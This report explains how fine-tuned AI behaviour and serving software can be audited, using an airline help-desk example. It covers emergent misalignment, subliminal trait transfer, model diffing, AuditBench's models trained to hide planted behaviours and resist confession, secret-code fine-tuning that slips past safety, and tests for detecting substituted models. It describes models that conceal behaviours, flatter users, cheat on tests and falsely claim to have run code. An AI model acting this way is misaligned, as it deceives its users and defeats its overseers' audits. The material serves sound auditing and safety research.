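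Some of these remedies may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate rose to 25%. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

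In another experiment, one fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes containing something poisonous, and the rest were recipes for harmless dishes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also found that after training on the teaching examples, which had looked safe in 2025, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was phrased like those examples.

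Fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt was only 0.41%, still about ten times its rate without the prompt. If some of the airline's transcripts show agents misleading customers, a general safety test might miss the consequences. The airline should also test with messages that look like its transcripts.

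Part of the cause may lie in the base model's pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, the strongest of which represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. A search for the features' origins in a million web documents from an open pretraining collection returned stories about villains and domination. If fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned from such stories, the airline can't find the whole explanation in its own data. It would also need the pretraining data,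 which the provider of a closed model will not show it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training examples in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, contain nothing that a reader would object to, whereas those in emergent misalignment are visibly bad.

The experiment starts with two copies of one model. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, through a system prompt or fine-tuning. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and they discard every answer that is not a plain list of numbers. Then they fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists. The student now tends to choose the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

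In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 lists for each teacher and animal. After training on lists from teachers with system prompts, Llama 3.1 8B named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time. Teachers can also pass on harmful traits, such as misalignment, in the same way. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the lists, and none could identify the trait.

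Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically, assuming that the teacher and student start with the same weights. In simplified form, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount *d*, which gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* lists how fast each output number changes as each weight changes. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by a multiple of *JᵀJd*. The dot product of this step with *d* is a multiple of ‖*Jd*‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves it closer. A student that started with other weights has a different *J*, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

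This fits early experiments, in which transfer between different models mostly failed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Different models represent concepts with different vectors, which would explain why the trait doesn't carry over between them.

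In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. These are the results for small Pythia models:

| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
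|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The probability that the student names the teacher's animal usually rose very little when the two models were unrelated, though it rose 61 points in one run. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer who trains on another company's outputs therefore faces less risk than one who trains on outputs from a model related to its own, but the risk isn't zero.

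Tang and colleagues also found evidence that the signal is not completely hidden. They drew new numbers at random, matching only how often the biased teacher used each one. These lists passed on 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A statistical test might therefore reveal that a dataset's numbers are unusual, but it would not reveal that they stand for owls.

The airline's safest course is to record which model and system prompt produced any generated text in its training data, since rereading the text would be a poor substitute for that record.

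### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the data doesn't reveal what a model learned, the model itself might. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning to find what changed is called model diffing. The work on toxic personas used a sparse autoencoder for this, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens:

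1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and record the activations halfway through the layers.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words with the logit lens or Patchscopes.
4. Add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning did.

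The results are often related to the fine-tuning data, even though the web texts are not. For a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers, the list of words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, it included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

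To measure how informative these results were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent worked out the broad aim for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

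The method works because all the fine-tuning examples have something in common. If every document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by always favouring cakes, even at the start of a text about football. This bias is a form of overfitting, and more varied data mostly removes it. When the researchers added as much ordinary web text as there was fine-tuning data, no agent could reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. Even a tenth as much web text weakened the trace considerably. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

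An airline that trains only on refund transcripts might well get a clear result from this method. Unfortunately, the result would probably be "refunds".

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

A harder test is to look for a behaviour that the model has learned to conceal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One flatters its users, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

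The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the model as having that behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess. The milder training gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger training also penalised confessions.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right, so the success rates are fairly generous. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, another language model wrote the openings of many plain texts, outside the chat format, and the audited model continued them. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, which is unsurprising because continuing a document is close to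 what they were trained to do.

Five tools that used the weights or activations, including sparse autoencoders and steering, helped on only one kind of model:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
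| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

A tool can lower an agent's success rate by sending it after false leads. One tool steered models towards honesty, but they then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate with it across all the models was only 22.3%. Agents also ignored useful evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for programming problems, but the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles.

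A black-box method sometimes succeeded where every white-box tool failed. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When the agent had this model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in almost every run on the versions with milder training.

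These results don't contradict the success of the Activation Difference Lens. None of AuditBench's tools compared the audited model with the original, and the models had been trained on more varied material, in which half of the example conversations were ordinary.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a different kind of test. An auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small random share of the weights change, usually 3–25% of an adapter. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly under this restriction, while other models should struggle.

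The auditor divides the score for the behaviour after restricted training by the score after unrestricted training. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but a previous team needed a very large search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the adapter's weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, using examples that were merely related to the planted behaviours.

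The auditor can test only for behaviours she already suspects, and a positive result doesn't show which messages trigger the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the test gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service have an advantage over most auditors because they hold the customer's data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Egler and colleagues gave all three to an agent and asked it to rate the danger of each fine-tuning job. In one job, the customer had taught the model a secret code. The agent learned the code from the examples, asked a dangerous question in it and decoded the harmful reply.

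With its best set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a large provider had 100 malicious jobs among 100,000, the agent would catch about 56 but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models.

Tracing a bad answer to the fine-tuning data can be easier once somebody has noticed the answer. Li and colleagues mixed a few harmful examples into ordinary data, then ranked every example by comparing its activations and gradients with those of a harmful answer. For Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of the top 100 were planted examples, compared with 42.5% for the next best method. But number lists from a teacher model with a preference for owls might not stand out from ordinary instructions the way overtly harmful examples do. Hadley and Gultepe point out that even correctly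 tracing an answer to such lists would not explain the connection between them.

### How far planted behaviours stand for natural ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, because they cannot score an audit without knowing the right answer. But a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

Several findings suggest that narrowly trained models are easier to audit than models with more diffuse problems. Narrow training leaves a strong trace that broad training doesn't, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their own models easier to audit. Wang and colleagues found that bad examples written by people, rather than by a model, caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

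Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confession. An airline's fine-tuning would not normally do that, so some accidental behaviours may come out in an ordinary conversation. Kane and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a method can work on natural behaviours, because nobody planted Qwen's false claims about running code. They also detected that Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, but in both cases they knew what they were looking for.

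The success rates are therefore useful for comparing methods on the same models, but the airline can't use them to estimate how likely it is to find a problem in its own models.

### What a downstream developer can document

The airline can still record the exact version of the base model (with a hash, if it has the weights), the origin of its transcripts, the training settings, and test results from before and after fine-tuning. It can also keep the adapter as a separate file so that an auditor can switch it on and off. It probably can't publish the transcripts, because they contain customers' personal details.

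A developer can document less if it fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service. The provider keeps the weights and the pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can compare activations. It may also keep the intermediate checkpoints, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's fine-tuning early. They lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

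### Testing a model's ancestry

It is easy to test whether one model descends from another if both have open weights. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay very close to its parent's, while models trained from separate random starts have unrelated weights. An adapter leaves an even clearer sign. If a company fine-tuned a model with a rank-32 adapter, subtracting the parent's matrix from the child's gives a matrix of rank 32 or less, apart from rounding, which would practically never happen with unrelated matrices. Someone who wants to hide the relationship can reorder the neurons without changing what the model does, but a tester can match them up again before comparing.

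Such checks can also expose honest mistakes. Researchers had released a set of Pythia models that supposedly started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues found that the models did not, so they had to train new ones for their experiments.

If the weights are secret, an outsider can only check whether two models continue the same prompts in the same words more often than unrelated models do. This is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text also tend to agree. Comparing weights can't show that a developer trained a model from scratch on another model's outputs. Subliminal learning makes this kind of link important too, but usually only the developer's records can establish it.

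### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become a provider under the European Union's AI Act. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations for most models, or one third of 10²⁵ for those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

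The airline's fine-tuning would fall far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of transcripts takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a third of the original training compute is 500,000 times that amount.

The rule is simple and spares thousands of small companies from paperwork meant for large developers. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since fine-tuning on 6,000 coding examples was enough to make GPT-4o praise Nazis. California's AB 2013 comes closer to addressing changes in behaviour, because it also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system, including through fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs.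 That test is harder to apply, because a company may not know that its model's behaviour has changed.

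## What prompts and serving software hide from users

Even if the airline documents its fine-tuning perfectly, much of its help desk remains unexplained, because other software determines what text the model receives, how its words are selected and what the passenger reads. If the airline rents the model, it also has to trust the provider about which model is running.

### From a message to an answer

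Suppose the airline rents a closed model and a passenger writes, "My flight was 45 days ago. Can I still get a refund?" A typical help desk handles the message like this:

1. The airline's software places the system prompt and the earlier conversation before the message. Most models keep nothing between requests, so the software resends the conversation each time and can leave parts of it out.
2. The software adds any notes it has stored about the passenger (often called memory), the policy passages it has retrieved, and results from other tools, such as her booking record.
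3. A filter may block the request.
4. The provider may add its own instructions. xAI, for example, inserts text before requests to the Grok models it sells to developers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).
5. A router may choose which model answers, perhaps sending easy questions to a cheaper one.
6. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and decoding settings control how the software picks one. The best-known setting is the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 99% and 1%, and a temperature of 2 makes them 75% and 25%.
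7. Another filter may check the answer before the passenger sees it.

| Layer | Passenger | Airline | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's system prompt | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Memory, retrieved passages, tool results | Mostly hidden | Visible | Visible if sent to the model |
| Provider's own instructions and filters | Hidden | Usually hidden | Visible |
| Router's choice of model | Hidden | At best, a name in the reply | Visible |
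| Decoding settings | Hidden | Visible if the airline sets them | Visible |
| Answer before the provider's filter | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

No one involved sees the whole exchange. The provider doesn't know which parts of the conversation the airline's software left out, and the airline doesn't know what the provider added. Some companies buy access to the model through a reseller, which can change the request without telling either side.

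### What a published system prompt shows

The system prompt is the easiest of these layers to publish, since it's ordinary text. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, checked eight leading developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their main systems. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to include the system prompt in a report on their model, but the report goes to the AI Office rather than the public, and it doesn't cover prompts written by companies like the airline.

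Hidden prompts can contain instructions that users would want to know about. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reports one example.

The best-documented cases of a prompt change altering a chatbot's behaviour involve Grok. In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reversed the change after users, who could read the prompt, pointed out the new line.

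On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. When a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it wrote about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI said nobody had authorised the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and stop employees from changing them without review.

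Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI partly blamed a line in its prompt telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. The company was updating the public copy by hand, and anyone who relied on it would have had the wrong text for the period when Grok posted the remarks.

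Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of its core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the published updates don't apply to developers who use the model through Anthropic's API. The published text also omits the descriptions of the tools available to the model, which Willison considers arguably more important than the published text for people who want to make full use of Claude.

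A public history of prompts is still useful. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two versions of Claude Fable and found a long new section against reproducing lyrics. Anthropic added it within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. Another new section, on copyrighted characters and designs, included an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude offered the same axolotl in nearly the same words. This is fairly good evidence that the published text was in use in that chat, because a model is unlikely to come up with that animal by chance.

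Users can also ask a chatbot for its instructions, but they can't fully trust the reply. One user got Grok 4 Heavy to print what looked like its system prompt, but Willison could not rule out that the model had searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

If nobody publishes the prompt, outsiders may notice a change in behaviour but be unable to find the cause. The United States government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. A new prompt, a new filter or a different model could each have caused the change.

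### Why a visible prompt doesn't predict its effect

In April 2026, while preparing its programming tool, Claude Code, for a new model that tended to write too much, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. But users complained that the tool had got worse, so Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed. One test showed that the new line lowered the scores of two models by 3%. Anthropic removed the line four days after release.

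A reader of that prompt would have seen a sensible request for brevity. Anthropic also failed to predict the request's effect, even though it had the prompt, the model and weeks to test them. Testing each line separately may not be enough, because Anthropic found that this line caused the damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Twenty optional lines can produce about a million different prompts to test.

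Two other changes had made the tool worse in the preceding weeks, and a user could not have found either by reading the full system prompt. One lowered the default amount of reasoning before each answer. The other was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from conversations that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the model seem forgetful. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

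Models also sometimes fail to follow their prompts. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three models that they were LLaMA, an assistant developed by Meta. Most of the answers were consistent with this, but some contradicted it, including one in which the model said that Mistral AI had trained it. A model may also follow a harmless instruction but change in unrelated ways. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a model that had seemed safe gave misaligned answers when it was asked to format them as a Python string.

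An airline can measure the effect of a line in its chatbot's prompt by running the same few hundred questions with and without that line. Even if the airline publishes the prompt, a passenger can't run this test unless she can also run the model with the airline's settings and documents.

### Which model is running

A provider can change a model without changing its name. It may update the model, send some requests to a cheaper one when demand is high, or compress the weights by storing each one in fewer bits (quantisation). A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at four bits, so the provider needs fewer GPUs.

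Cai and colleagues examined whether a customer could detect such changes. Most of their experiments compared open-weight models with compressed copies of the same models:

| Test | Result | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It usually named its family and developer, but gave its size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time | Put a false name in the system prompt |
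| Train a classifier to recognise its writing | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing | Use a compressed copy |
| Compare many of its answers with the real model's | No better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy | Substitute only some answers |
| Give it standard benchmarks | On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8% | Recognise the test questions and send them to the real model |
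| Compare its token probabilities with the real model's | The most sensitive test, though different hardware and software also caused differences | Stop revealing the probabilities |

The classifier does much better when the substitute is a different model. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of classifier told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models in one family with 80%. Compression is a fairly mild form of substitution that often leaves performance almost unchanged, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

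Users can't reliably check which model a service runs by comparing its exact text with the output of a local copy. Cai and colleagues set several commercial services to choose the most likely token every time, and across 100 questions their outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy. Differences in rounding and serving software can change a token, and every later token depends on it.

### Testing against many honest configurations

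In statistical terms, an auditor starts from the assumption that the provider is honest (the null hypothesis) and raises an alarm only if the answers would be very unlikely under it. The simplest version of the assumption is

*P*(answers from the service) = *P*(answers from the claimed model)

This is too strict, because an honest provider can run the right model with a different temperature, a penalty for repetition or an extra system prompt. Each changes the probabilities. A fairer assumption is that there is some legitimate configuration *c*, in a set *C* of such configurations, for which

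*P*(answers from the service) = *P*(answers from the claimed model under *c*)

Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. Enlarging the set *C* reduces the number of honest providers that fail the test, but also makes it easier for a dishonest one to pass.

In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, proposed a test built around this problem. It relies on the observation that an unusual setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that are very unlikely for the claimed model. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights and proceeds as follows:

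1. Send the service 200 ordinary prompts.
2. Run the claimed model over each answer and add up the surprisal of the tokens, −log *p*. Subtract the total the model would expect for its own text, and divide by the standard deviation. The result is *z*.
3. Find the temperature at which the 200 values of *z* add up to about zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
4. Count the answers whose *z* is still above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than a set number.

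Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Answers sampled from it would contain about three of the less likely tokens on average. An answer with four is unremarkable (*z* = 0.6), while an answer with ten counts as atypical (*z* = 4.3).

Mei and colleagues set the threshold by simulating honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of audits did not exceed, and they used the largest of these counts as the threshold. It was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

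They tried the test on 26 services that offered one of two open-weight models with ordinary settings, and it wrongly accused none of them in more than 6.9% of audits. For substitution, they simulated providers who secretly answered some requests with another model. These are the detection rates for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
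|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the figure in the fourth row from 69% to 93%. It did not improve the result in the last row, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model and the test could barely detect it. Two earlier methods, including the one Cai and colleagues used to compare many answers, detected essentially none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared them.

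How often the test flags honest providers depends on which configurations the auditor includes. When the auditor left out repetition and similar penalties, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. It also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The test isn't designed to catch compression, because it counts compressed copies of the model as legitimate. The simulations replaced answers at random, but a real provider might replace only answers to easy questions, which the two models would answer in much the same way.

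The airline couldn't use this test on a closed model, because it would have no copy of the weights to run.

### What audits of resellers found

Two 2026 studies of companies that resell access to other developers' models suggest that the risk is real. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models by features of their answers, such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was right. They then sent the same 55 questions five times to each of ten resellers.

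The classifier recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service. Among the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and three were below 50%. A low share doesn't prove substitution, because Lin and colleagues trained the classifiers on official services with fixed settings, and a reseller that changed the settings or added instructions might also score low. Such changes seem unlikely to explain a share as low as 13%, but they could explain some of the moderate ones.

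They also held 25-turn conversations to check whether each service remembered the identity they had given the model at the start and the user's latest preference. The official GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five conversations, while one reseller passed in only one. The reseller may have used a weaker model or dropped the early messages without telling users, to save money. Another charged $11.09 for GPT-4o requests that should have cost $6.81 according to its own prices and usage figures. Eight of the ten charged the right amount.

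Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models in countries such as China, where some American developers don't offer theirs. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models from each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to special questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, it identified a different model from the one advertised. What one service sold as GPT-4o mini looked like the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and what two services sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model.

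On test services whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. A 3% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm in 24 tests, fewer than the 11 mismatches found. However, in four of the 11, LLMmap identified a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A provider trying to save money would have little reason to make such a substitution, so some of the mismatches may have another cause.

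A service could pass the identity check and still perform badly. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% at Google's own service. The cause is unknown. Different models can also score similarly on one benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%, but on competition mathematics it scored 3.3%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o mini.

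### Stronger ways to verify an answer

All of these tests infer the model from its answers. With the provider's cooperation, a customer could get more direct evidence.

In deterministic inference, the provider fixes the order of calculations and the random choices, so anyone with the same weights, input and settings can reproduce the answer exactly. An auditor could then rerun a few answers and treat any difference as an error or a substitution. If the overhead resembles that in training, it would be fairly small on identical machines but large across different chips. The auditor also needs the weights, which rules out closed models unless the developer gives the auditor access.

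Attested inference uses a trusted execution environment to certify which program and weights produced an answer. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slowed Llama 3 8B on a single NVIDIA H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, about 3%, and the first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The 3% figure is more relevant to commercial providers, which usually handle many requests at once, though the test used a small model and one GPU.

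A closed provider could use this method without revealing its weights, by publishing a hash of them. The airline could then check that the model answering in April was the one it had tested in March. The certificate covers only what runs inside the protected part of the chip, so a router or filter elsewhere could still change the request or the answer. The provider must also let outsiders inspect the serving software, because they can learn very little from a certified hash of a secret program.

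A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from a committed set of weights without relying on special hardware. Producing the proof would take far more computing than producing the answer. Even Liang and colleagues' fast system takes about two minutes to produce a proof for a model far smaller than the leading ones. That delay might be acceptable for an occasional audit but not for a help desk.

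Of the options, signed logs require the fewest resources. For every answer, the provider would record the model version, full input, settings and output, and sign a hash of the record. If each record also contained the hash of the previous one, the provider couldn't alter an old record without breaking the chain. In a dispute about a refund, the airline could show what the provider had certified at the time. But a signature doesn't prove that a record is true, since a provider could sign a record that misstated which model it used.

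### What providers could reveal now, and why they don't

Providers could reveal much of what this software hides without any new techniques. The software that assembles a prompt has the exact text, including any memory and tool descriptions, and could show it to the user on request. Providers also know which model the router chose, how many bits each weight has and which decoding settings they used. They could include all of this in the reply and announce changes before making them. New techniques are needed to prove such statements about a large closed model with little computation, and to predict from a prompt what the model will do.

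One reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse, since a detailed description of a filter helps people evade it. This is a good reason not to publish every rule, but a weaker one for hiding system prompts, because determined users can often extract at least part of the text by asking. Secrecy then mainly affects users who don't try. Anthropic and xAI have also been publishing their prompts for more than a year.

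Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for withholding token probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that after researchers reconstructed a model's full output distribution using a setting that let customers adjust those probabilities, several providers removed or restricted the setting. This protected information about the models but made them harder to audit. A company's choice of router or compression may also be commercially sensitive, since it reveals how the company cuts costs. xAI's licence lets anyone reuse its prompts, so the company evidently sees less need to protect them.

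The stronger remedies are the hardest to adopt. Attestation needs suitable chips and software that outsiders can inspect, and full logs take up storage and contain customers' personal details. A provider can also lose business if it admits to compressing a model or using a cheaper one at busy times while its competitors say nothing. The airline has some leverage because it can require the model version, precision and settings in its contract, and can audit the service when it has the weights. The passenger has no contract with the provider, so she depends on the airline to do this.
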